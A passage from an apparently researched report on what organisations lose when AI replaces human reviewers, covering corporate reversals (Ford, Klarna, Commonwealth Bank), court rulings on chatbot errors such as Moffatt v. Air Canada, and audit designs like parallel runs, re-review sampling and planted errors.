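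Ford's recall count also doesn't show whether its new cars are better. Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, almost twice the previous record for any carmaker. About 40 of them repeated earlier software recalls, because an audit had found that Ford could not be sure the repairs were properly installed, though Ford would have broken the record without them. Ford had also doubled the size of the team that looks for safety problems. In *Ford has spent 18 months trying to fix quality problem* (LaReau, 2025), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety pointed to pressure from the US safety regulator. A company that looks harder for old faults will issue more recalls, even if its new cars are better.

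The JD Power ranking has the opposite weakness. It reflects only the first 90 days of ownership, so it would miss a part that wears out after three years. The survey also covers matters of taste and convenience, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in 2026. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Fords, down 21% from 193 a year earlier. The industry figure fell 9%, from 192 to 175, so Ford improved much more than average, but part of its gain reflects an industry-wide improvement.

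Ford gives several reasons for that gain besides the veterans. It put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under one leader in 2023, and over several years replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders in those areas. It brought suppliers into the design process earlier, and it now runs hundreds of thousands of automated tests on software before installing it. Its biggest improvement was in infotainment, and Ford attributes that improvement to better software. Reviews by veteran hardware engineers probably don't explain it. Those reviews may have prevented serious faults that would not have appeared in the survey yet, and Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones on the road.

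### An AI check that worked at a Ford plant

One of Ford's cameras has a better record than the headlines would suggest. At Van Dyke Electric Powertrain Center in Michigan, workers fit rubber seals into pumps that cool the motors of hybrid cars. In 2023 an average of 35 pumps a month went into transmissions with defective seals. The plant installed an AI camera in January 2024 to photograph the part and stop the line's work on it if something looked wrong. The Bend Bulletin gives the monthly number of defective pumps:

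| Month | Pumps rejected for defective seals |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 26 |
| January 2024 (camera installed) | 17 |
| February 2024 | 13 |
| March 2024 | 0 |

The number of faulty pumps that got past the station stayed at zero through the summer. This is more useful evidence than how often the camera raised an alarm. The number had already been falling from a peak of 63 in June 2023, and there was no similar station without a camera for comparison. Even so, several months at zero would be hard to explain by chance. Ford added this check to an existing process, though, so the result does not show what would happen if cameras replaced people.

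Ford's totals for all its cameras are much less informative. By 2026 the cameras had made 150 million inspections and flagged 400,000 problems, about one in every 375 inspections. Ford described these, according to WardsAuto, as problems that a worker "may have missed". The totals don't show how many flags were correct, how many of the real defects a worker would have caught anyway, or how many the cameras missed. Ford's product manager for the system concedes that defects can still go unnoticed at the station where workers fit the part. The company has recently begun taking finished engines apart to look for faults, according to The News International's *Ford major move to cut engine recalls* (2026). This could reveal some of the defects that both people and cameras miss.

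### Commonwealth Bank's missing capacity

In 2025 Commonwealth Bank replaced more than 40 customer service jobs with an AI voice bot. The bank claimed that calls had fallen, but Quartz reports that they had surged. After the union challenged the cuts, the bank reversed them and admitted that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations".

That admission is strong evidence that the bank misjudged how many people it needed, but not that the bot gave wrong answers. The bank no longer had enough capacity to answer customers, whereas an organisation that replaces its reviewers may lose the ability to catch errors without any backlog building up.

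Even an accurate count of calls would be a poor test of the bot. Calls can rise because customers ring back when the bot fails to help them, or for an unrelated reason, such as a fault in the bank's app. They can fall because the bot solves problems, or because customers believe a wrong answer and don't ring again. If calls had been falling, as the bank claimed, it would still have needed to check a sample of the bot's answers.

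Quartz groups the bank with IBM, where AI handled about 94% of requests to the human resources department and could not resolve the other 6%, some of which required ethical judgment. IBM later announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the US in 2026. But Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, gave a different reason for the hiring, saying that without new junior staff the company would run short of experienced people in three to five years. The hiring also covers all of IBM's businesses, so it is not a clear reversal of the AI replacement in human resources.

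The 94% also counts requests the AI handled, whether correctly or not. Suppose 2% of its answers were wrong. Of every 10,000 requests, IBM would easily see the 600 the AI could not resolve, but it would have to look for the 188 wrong answers among the other 9,400.

### Klarna's "lower quality"

In 2024 Klarna said its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents, much faster than they did. By December it said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He said customers would always be able to reach a person.

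When Klarna began hiring people again, it added only a few to a service that still relied mostly on AI. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the company had taken on two freelance agents in a pilot scheme that would let people work from home at hours of their choice. A spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and, apart from hiring these freelancers, was still not replacing employees who left.

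Siemiatkowski published no figures for quality, such as the share of wrong answers or of customers who had to ask again. It is unclear whether the chatbot made more mistakes than people did or could not help with difficult requests. One outside test points to the second explanation. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, found that the chatbot recited Klarna's documents accurately and quickly passed other questions to human staff. A chatbot that does this will disappoint some customers but not mislead them. However, a single user's test cannot show how it treated millions of customers.

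### How each problem came to light

The companies learned of their problems from different signals, each of which could have missed other failures:

| Company | Signal | Time taken | What the signal could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Warranty costs and recalls | Several years | Faults that have not yet appeared |
| Commonwealth Bank | Number of calls | Less than a year | Wrong answers that customers believed |
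| Klarna | Not disclosed | About a year after it publicised the chatbot's output | Unknown |

Ford's problem took the longest to become clear, probably because a design fault may surface only after years of driving, while a bank can see its phone queues grow within days. Even visible mistakes do not always bring a quick decision. Ivanova recalls that McDonald's tested AI ordering at its drive-throughs for three years, during which the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order of 260 Chicken McNuggets.

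### Why these stories are a biased sample

Reversals reported in the news cannot show how often replacement fails. In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 companies each replace their reviewers with AI. In the first group, ten companies start missing more errors, and all ten notice and change course. In the second, fifty start missing more errors, but only ten notice and change course. Reporters would find ten reversals in each group, even though failure was five times as common in the second.

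Failures probably go unnoticed more often in checking than in customer service, where callers soon complain about a long wait. This may be partly why two of these three well-known cases concern customer service.

Successful replacements can be just as hard to find. If AI catches as many errors as the people it replaced, newspapers have nothing to report. Companies advertise their savings, but Klarna's comparison with 700 agents measured the amount of work, not its quality. The breast-screening trials document a successful partial replacement far better than any company account here.

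Executives also choose when to admit a mistake. Ford described its mistake in the same week that it celebrated the JD Power result, when it already had a success to report. Its current leaders, many of them new, may also find it convenient to criticise earlier decisions. But a company that still promotes AI to its investors has little to gain by inventing a failure, so Poon's general point is somewhat credible even without figures.

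Companies may misstate the reason for the original cuts too. Employers gave AI as the reason for 38,579 US job cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month. Some management experts suspect companies of blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Such a company may later rehire people because its finances have improved rather than because it discovered a weakness in AI.

Surveys cover more companies than the well-known cases but have their own biases. Nearly one in three US hiring managers surveyed by Robert Half said they had cut a job because of AI and then brought someone back to do the same or similar work. Orgvue found that 39% of the business leaders it surveyed had cut jobs as part of introducing AI, and that 55% of those called the cuts a mistake. Headlines tend to quote the 55%, which is about 21% of everyone surveyed. Robert Half is a staffing firm and Orgvue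 sells workforce planning software, so both benefit if employers worry about cutting the wrong people.

Neither result measures missed errors. A leader might regret job cuts because of low morale, slow service or the cost of rehiring. Leaders who have not noticed that checks were lost will not report regret over it, so the surveys could undercount failures of checking even if they exaggerate regret in general.

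In IBM's survey of 2,000 chief executives, respondents reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and 64% said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. IBM sells AI and advice on using it, which is a reason for caution about the exact numbers. But if the answers are even roughly right, many companies adopt AI without making the comparison they would need to find out later whether they had lost anything.

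## Chatbot errors before courts and tribunals

A legal ruling usually records a chatbot's wrong answer, how it came to light and what it cost, whereas a company that reverses a decision can choose how much to reveal about what went wrong. In the best-known chatbot case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the tribunal awarded a passenger C$650.88 in damages because of one wrong answer about refunds. Such rulings show that companies can be liable for what their chatbots tell customers, but not how often chatbots are wrong, because a case begins only when someone notices an error, can prove it and persists.

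These chatbots answered customers' questions and did not review anyone's work. But nobody checked their answers before customers relied on them, so customers had to catch any errors themselves.

### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling after a death in the family. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page on the website that ruled out applications after travel.

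Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned whether customers could apply afterwards. Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight to Toronto and $845.38 for the flight back, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November.

Moffatt and Air Canada were still exchanging emails in February 2023, when Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later, nearly three months after Moffatt's conversation with the chatbot, an employee conceded that it had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer.

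### Why Air Canada lost

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as one of *negligent misrepresentation*. A seller commits this wrong if it fails to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and a customer suffers a loss as a result. Moffatt had to show that each of five things was more likely than not:

| What Moffatt had to prove | What supported it |
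|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was selling a service to a consumer |
| It gave untrue or misleading information | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's own page, and an employee had called it misleading |
| It did so negligently | The airline argued only that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the information | A customer has no reason to know which part of a website is accurate |
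| This caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The well-known claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of this argument. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

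The finding on reasonable care is more relevant to measurement. The law required Air Canada to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that every answer was right. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. The airline might have argued that it had tested the chatbot and found that errors were rare, but the decision mentions no such evidence. The tribunal therefore never considered how many wrong answers a careful company's chatbot may give, or whether a good test record would have been a defence.

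Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without supplying them and disputed Moffatt's figures without offering its own, so a better-prepared company might win a similar case.

Rivers set the damages at the difference between what Moffatt had paid and what the flights would have cost at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges. This came to $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and tribunal fees. The calculation contains two mistakes. The ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, not the $1,630.36 in the decision, and the parts of the reduced outbound fare add up to $464.23, not $474.23. With the correct sums, the damages would have been $670.88. Rivers also replaced Moffatt's figure for the price difference, which was right, with one that was $10 too low. Careful human work can contain errors too, and a reader would have to redo the sums to find these.

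### How far the decision reaches

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind any other court. The tribunal hears small claims for less than $5,000 and handles about 8,800 disputes of all kinds a year, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a post to fellow lawyers on a mailing list, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees it as a small step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools.

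It is also unclear whether the chatbot used AI, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, suggests that it may have matched keywords to scripted replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. This is plausible because the conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. There is no evidence that the chatbot had replaced a person who checked answers, so we cannot conclude from the case that automation made Air Canada's information less accurate.

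### Later rulings

A German case from May 2026 involved a chatbot that did use AI. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW brought the case and published the judgment. On 3 April 2025 someone asked the company's chatbot three direct questions about the doctors' qualifications. Its answers gave the doctors three different specialist titles. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and two of the titles do not exist.

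According to the company, an outside developer had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts, which did not call the two doctors specialists. If so, checking those texts would not have revealed the error, and someone had to check the chatbot's answers to find it.

The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that nobody controlled its individual answers. The court held that the chatbot was a tool for communicating with patients and that its answers were the company's own conduct. The company had easily stopped the false answers after the association's warning letter by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for specialist, which showed that it had enough control over them.

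Given this reasoning, the court did not need to decide whether the company had been careful, but it added that the company would have lost on that question too, because patients would obviously ask whether the doctors were specialists and the company could have made sure the answer was correct before launch. The court did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

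The judges also rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes, reasoning that many especially trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. The judges cited no research for this, but their view fits the experiments on algorithm appreciation.

The court banned the false titles, ordered the company to pay €260 for the warning letter and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each future breach. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

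A Chinese user sued an AI developer over a chatbot's error and lost. In June 2025 the developer's app gave the user a false address for a university campus, insisted it was correct and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that the user proved the error with official admissions documents and sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that AI cannot make a legally binding promise and that the developer had not authorised the system to make one on its behalf.

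Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat such apps as a service, so the provider is liable for an error only if it was also at fault. The ruling in Hamm was different, but so were the facts of the case. Aesthetify could easily have checked what its chatbot said about the company's two directors, whereas the developer of a general-purpose app cannot check answers on every subject.

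False answers can also harm people who never used the chatbot. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had not corrected the summaries after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), Schneier and Sanders welcome the ruling and note that the court rejected Google's defence that users can check the answers themselves.

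DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US decision as of June 2026. However, a 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance in November 2026 on a situation much like Moffatt's. Under existing law, a business can be responsible if its chatbot promises a refund policy that the business does not offer, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

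### Cursor's invented policy

Some chatbot errors do widespread damage without reaching a court. In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support, and an AI system named "Sam" replied, falsely, that Cursor allowed only one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

The user did not suspect either fact, according to *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). When the user described the reply on Reddit, other customers took it as official confirmation that the rules had changed. Fortune reports a wave of cancellations.

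Unlike Moffatt, the user could not point to a page that contradicted the bot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* observes that an invented policy sent through a company's support channel carries the same authority as a real one. The false policy became a public issue because it annoyed many programmers who talk to each other online. If the bot had invented a rule that affected only one customer, that person might have accepted it or quietly cancelled.

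### Which errors customers can find

The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* promised too much, and the error came to light when the airline refused to pay. If it had instead told a customer who qualified for a reduced fare that none was available, the customer would probably have paid the full fare and never known about the mistake. Complaints are therefore more likely to reveal answers that promise too much than answers that deny people something they are owed.

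Customers who notice an error still have to contest it. Moffatt had a screenshot, wrote to the airline for months and waited until February 2024 for a decision. Many people would not do this for a few hundred dollars. Some may find it easier to challenge an answer if they can reach a person. Starting in January, California will require businesses to try to connect customers with one within 15 minutes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

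Settlements keep more errors out of court rulings. The activist Robby Starbuck sued in April 2025, alleging that an AI chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the parties settled four months later, so no court ruled on the claim.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 wrong answers a year. If a tenth of the customers notice, a tenth of those have proof, and a tenth of those pursue the matter and win, ten claims will succeed. The number of successful claims depends on how many errors people notice as well as how many the chatbot makes, so it is a poor guide to which chatbot is more accurate. News of companies that changed course has the same limitation.

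The Aesthetify case shows a more promising way to find errors, which is to ask the chatbot test questions. Three simple questions exposed the problem, and the judgment mentions no patient who complained or lost money. The questions could not show how often the chatbot was wrong, however, because whoever asked them chose a subject where an error seemed likely or would matter.

### Whether liability gives companies a reason to measure

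If each of those ten customers wins $812, the company pays $8,120 a year. If a wrong answer costs a customer $50 on average, the 10,000 wrong answers cost customers $500,000, and the company pays less than 2% of that.

An audit might still pay for itself. Checking a random sample of 1,500 answers for three minutes each would take 75 hours and cost $3,000 at $40 an hour. It would measure an error rate of 3% to within about one percentage point. If the company used the results to halve its errors, it would save $4,060 a year in claims, which would cover the audit but leave little for the repairs. At a company with a tenth as many errors, the saving would be only $406. In the first case customers would save $250,000, so the audit is well worth doing for the company and its customers combined, even where the company has little reason to pay for it.

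The best argument that even small claims can change companies' behaviour is that companies can lose more than the award. McMillan points out that the dispute over $812.02 made international news, and Cursor lost customers without any ruling. A ruling against one company also warns others. DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable however careful they were, for what chatbots say on their websites. It advises companies to test, monitor and audit their chatbots.

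But a company can often avoid these costs without measuring anything. McMillan advises companies to test rigorously before launch, but also to consider settling such disputes out of court. Settling avoids publicity, so other customers do not learn of the error. A company can also correct only the answer that caused the complaint. Air Canada said it would update its chatbot, and Aesthetify blocked one word. Neither decision mentions a wider check of the chatbot's other answers. Even the threatened fine of €250,000 applies only to the titles the court banned.

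The type of liability also affects whether companies measure errors. Where a claimant must prove fault, a company with a record of careful testing has a better defence, and Liang advises providers to keep logs of incidents and controls. But test records could hurt a company that found a high error rate and did nothing, so some managers may prefer not to know. Under strict liability, a company gains no legal advantage from not knowing its error rate, but it has an incentive to measure only if it expects to pay for enough of its errors.

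Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* argues that companies are likely to learn of a breach only from the faulty answer, because nobody can foresee everything a chatbot might say. That is too pessimistic, because a company can read a random sample of real conversations without predicting what the chatbot will say, and may find errors that no customer has noticed.

Liability of this size gives companies a good reason to test obvious questions and fix the answers people complain about, but only a weak reason to measure the overall error rate. Companies would have a stronger reason to measure it if awards were larger or errors were more likely to be discovered. If consumer associations routinely tested chatbots and one wrong answer in 100 led to an $812 payment, instead of one in 1,000, the company in the example would owe $81,200 a year and could easily justify a $3,000 audit.

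## Audits that can show what was lost

A company that learns of errors only from complaints can correct each one, as Air Canada said it would, but it won't know how many others got through. To find out what it would lose by replacing its reviewers, it has to have them and the AI check the same items before the reviewers leave. Later audits can show how many errors the AI misses, but not how many of those the former reviewers would have caught.

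### Running people and AI side by side

In a parallel run, human reviewers work as usual while the AI judges the same items in the background. Only the reviewers' decisions take effect. The reviewers and the AI don't see each other's verdicts, since these could influence their own. Experts then decide which items contain errors, without knowing who flagged them.

This audit measures how many errors the people and the AI each catch, how many sound items each wrongly flags, and how often both miss the same error. The people are already doing the reviewing, so the extra cost is mainly the experts' time and the savings the company gives up while it waits. Lijo recommends a similar blind audit where people use AI as an assistant. The auditor examines finished work from people with and without the tool, so the comparison includes any AI errors that people corrected and any that they let through.

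A parallel run can mislead if reviewers take extra care because they know about it, or if the supplier tunes the AI on the test items. The result applies only to the version of the AI tested and the kinds of items that arrived during the run. If the experts examine only the items on which people and AI disagreed, they will find none of the errors that both missed.

### Re-reviewing what the AI approved

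After AI replaces human reviewers, an expert can re-examine a random sample of the items it approved. Suppose an AI system checks 100,000 items a month, correctly stops 700 faulty ones and approves 98,200. An expert reads 3,000 of the approved items and finds that nine, or 0.3%, are faulty. That suggests about 295 faulty items among all those approved, and a detection rate of about 70% (700 ÷ 995).

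The estimate is rough because, with nine errors in the sample, the detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 84%. The company can make it more precise by combining several months of results. At five minutes an item, the re-review takes 250 hours a month.

The expert needs more time and evidence than the original check allowed. An expert who reads the same letter as quickly as the AI did, without the claim file, will probably miss some of the same errors. Mixing in some flagged items, with the verdicts hidden, keeps the expert from assuming that every item is sound.

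Many organisations re-examine only what a system flagged, often because those are the decisions people dispute. This shows how many of the flags were wrong, but not how many problems the system missed.

### Michigan re-examined only its accusations

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud in claims for unemployment benefits. It applied fixed rules and was not AI of the kind that learns from data. The state later re-examined the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The final figures come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

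| Who made the original finding | Findings re-examined | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still uses the figure in an explainer on the state's $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused.

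Investigators may have prevented many wrong accusations, but the gap of 41 percentage points does not measure their effect, because the state did not assign cases at random. The cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger or weaker than the others from the start.

The investigators' own record was poor, partly because they had to apply the same rules as the computer, including faulty ones. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) analysed 6,872 reversals of findings that had involved staff. In 72% of them, the agency had spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have worked while claiming. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

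In another 22.5% of these reversals, the reviewers had information that arrived, or that they obtained, only after the original decision. An audit that uses better evidence than the reviewer had will therefore find mistakes the reviewer could not have avoided. Auditors should count those mistakes separately, because they call for better evidence rather than a better reviewer.

An audit's error rate also depends on what counts as wrong. The Talent Investment Agency said most of the people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. A system that only had to spot overpayments would have scored much better on the same cases.

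Michigan's figures also show how little an organisation can learn from appeals. The state reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases from the same period, about 7% of the total, even though people have every reason to contest a false accusation of fraud.

The review covered only people the state had accused. To estimate how much fraud MiDAS missed, the state would also have had to investigate a random sample of claims the system had cleared.

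### How the United States re-examines food-aid decisions

SNAP, the US food-aid programme, checks decisions that nobody has questioned. Each month, states draw a random sample of households that receive benefits. Auditors re-examine each household's case file, interview the household again and look for further evidence. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) re-reviews about half of them, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*.

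The result is a payment error rate, the total of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits paid. USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year. Because the audit does not depend on complaints, it can find overpayments that no recipient would report. But a sample of recipients leaves out people whom a state wrongly refused, so finding those errors requires a separate sample of people who were refused.

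The interviews are essential. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, the file may look perfect. A caseworker and an AI system could both approve it, and rereading it would not reveal the error.

The audit has also failed badly, although its sampling method was sound. States received bonuses for low error rates and faced penalties for high ones. Harden (2017), in *Statement of Gil Harden*, told the US Senate that in all eight states auditors visited, consultants or state committees had looked for ways to argue away errors in the sampled cases. Reported error rates fell by 21% to 85% in states that hired such consultants. USDA published no national rate for 2015 because some of the states' data were unreliable. Virginia and Wisconsin paid about $7 million each to settle claims over the practice.

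The department's definition of bias in *SNAP QC Update* would suit any audit. It includes giving error cases, but not the others, extra scrutiny after the sample is drawn. If reviewers recheck only the errors, the error rate can fall but not rise, even if every correction is justified. A company that wants to reconsider doubtful cases should therefore re-examine some of the apparently sound ones in the same way. The team whose work is being audited should not decide which errors count.

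The temptation is about to grow. From October 2027, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways to find errors before payment in the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that started at or above that limit:

| Method | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
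|---|---|
| Staff check only what AI flags | 19 |
| Staff search the cases that a statistical model ranks as riskiest | 25 |
| Staff check AI flags, then search cases without flags | 26 |

Of the two methods that include a human search, the one without AI typically cost about seven times as much when both reached the target. The simulation supports using AI and keeping people to look for errors it did not flag. In Massachusetts, staff who checked only the AI's flags ran out of errors to correct while the state was still above the limit.

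The simulation used no actual AI system, and its results depend on assumptions about what one could do. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and none that came from information the applicant had withheld. Under different assumptions about which errors AI can detect, flags alone brought between 14 and 27 jurisdictions below the limit. The simulation also assumed that people checked every flag, so it does not show what AI would achieve without them. The quality-control sample would be a good place to test that, because auditors have already established which of its cases contain errors.

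### Planted errors

An organisation can plant known errors in real work and count how many its reviewers find. Airports routinely do this with software that inserts a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software gives the security officer immediate feedback on whether the item was planted.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at one European airport over four years. The software added these images to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real forbidden items, and officers who did well on the planted images were more likely to find the real items too. Planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are better.

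Planted images are a poor guide to the share of real threats that officers find. Officers found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted ones. Buser and colleagues warn that an officer who finds 90% of planted images will probably not find 90% of real threats.

Planted items can be easier to spot because they look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 officers images from an airport's system. In about one image in six, the planted item had a visible flaw, such as lying at an odd angle to everything around it. Poor alignment made items easier to find. The researchers estimate that without it, officers would have missed 12.8% of planted items instead of 11.7%. This effect is small, so visible flaws probably explain only a little of the gap between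 planted and real items.

Scores can also rise without any gain in skill. Officers at the airport in the larger study found more planted items over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had got used to the images. The airport had replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

Planted errors may also be easier for people to catch than for AI, or the reverse, which would skew a comparison between them. For example, deleting a paragraph from a letter might leave a gap in the numbering that software detects and a person overlooks. The AI would then do better on the planted errors even if both did equally well on natural ones. Auditors can reduce this risk by reusing real errors that once reached customers, and by checking whether people and AI differ by a similar amount on planted errors and on the natural errors from a parallel run.

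Each planted error takes little effort, but someone has to make it realistic, keep it secret and remove it before it does harm. Reviewers also need separate tests on items without errors, since a reviewer who flags everything would find every planted error. The method tests only for the kinds of errors its designers thought of.

### Tracking what happens afterwards

A company can also record who checked each item and link that record to later complaints, refunds, recalls or repairs. This costs little once the records exist, and it shows which missed errors caused harm. But the results come late and leave out errors that nobody noticed.

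The comparison becomes much more useful if the company assigns items to people or AI at random. Suppose customers report only one wrong letter in ten. If letters checked by AI lead to twice as many justified complaints as letters checked by people, the AI is probably missing about twice as many errors. The under-reporting largely cancels out because it affects both groups, provided customers are equally likely to notice the errors each reviewer misses. The Swedish breast-screening trial combined random assignment with later diagnoses in this way.

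### An audit for 100,000 items a month

Suppose a team checks 100,000 items a month, spends three minutes on each, and wants to know whether AI could take over. About 1% of the items contain an error. The company could run this audit:

1. Before it starts, the company writes down what counts as an error, which errors are severe, and what result would justify the switch.
2. For two months, the team reviews every item as usual. The AI judges the same items, and neither sees the other's verdicts.
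3. Experts examine every item that either side flagged, plus 3,200 random items a month that both approved. They see all of these in mixed order, without any verdicts.
4. A second expert independently examines one in ten of these items, and a third settles any disagreement.

A month's results might look like this:

| Verdicts | Items | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged the item | 800 | 600 |
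| Only the team flagged it | 1,000 | 200 |
| Only the AI flagged it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Both approved it | 97,200 | about 100 |

The team caught 800 errors and the AI caught 700, or 87.5% as many. That ratio is reliable because it does not depend on how many errors both missed. The detection rates are less certain because the 3,200 random items would contain only about three errors. The number that both missed could be anywhere from about 20 to 270, which would put the team's detection rate anywhere from 69% to 87%.

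The experts would examine 6,000 items a month. At five minutes each, that takes 500 hours, and the second readings add another 50. The total is 11% of the 5,000 hours the team spends reviewing.

The company might decide in advance to switch only if it can be 95% confident that the AI catches at least 95% as many errors as the team, with a separate limit on false alarms. If the second month resembled the first, the confidence interval would run from about 85% to 90%, and the AI would fail. An AI exactly as good as the team would pass this test about nine times in ten after two months, but only about two times in three after one. (This assumes that each side catches 150 errors a month that the other misses.)

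Even if the AI failed the test, the company might do better to add it to the team than to replace anyone. Together, the team and the AI caught 900 errors a month, 100 more than the team alone. To catch those extra errors, someone would have to examine the 1,000 items that only the AI flagged, which takes about 83 hours.

An overall pass would not be enough either, because an average can hide a decline in one language or on one type of error. If 5% of errors are severe, two months would produce only about 100 of them. By planting 300 more, the company could measure each side's detection rate on severe errors to within about five percentage points, though the doubts about planted errors would still apply. A language that accounts for 2% of the items would produce about 40 errors in two months, which is too few to draw a conclusion. The team should keep reviewing that language until a longer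 audit provides enough evidence. The company should also choose which languages and error types to compare in advance, because among dozens of comparisons, some will make the AI look better or worse by chance.

### When to bring people back

Suppose a better AI system passes the test by catching 800 of the 1,000 errors. The company then has an expert re-examine 3,000 approved items a month and expects to find about six errors. It might decide that if the expert finds 11 or more, people will take over the review again until the company knows why.

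If nothing had changed, an alert would occur by chance in about one month in 20. If the AI's detection rate had fallen from 80% to 60%, an alert would occur in about two months out of three. The company could make false alerts rarer by setting a higher limit, but it would take longer to notice a real decline. A rise in escaped errors can also mean that more faulty items are arriving. Planting errors regularly helps to distinguish this from a decline in detection, since the AI should still catch its usual share of the planted errors if only the number of faulty items has changed.

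The expert who reads these samples will see about one error in 500 items, and people tend to miss rare errors. Planting errors in the sample would help keep the expert alert and show roughly what share the expert misses. If the expert catches only 80% of the planted errors, the company should lower the limit of 11 to match.

The company should set the rule in advance because, by the time the rule applies, it will have stopped paying the reviewers and restoring them will look expensive. A manager who decides after the fact can always find a reason to wait another month. The rule should therefore specify who makes the change, how quickly, and which people will do the work.

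The last point is the hardest, since the company cannot restore a team that no longer exists. It could keep some reviewers and have them check 5% of items without seeing the AI's verdicts. That would take 250 hours a month, about as long as the expert's re-review. Even with both, the company would save about 90% of the original reviewing time, not counting time spent on flagged items. The 5% check would also let the company keep comparing people with the AI as both change.

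### Who supplies the right answers

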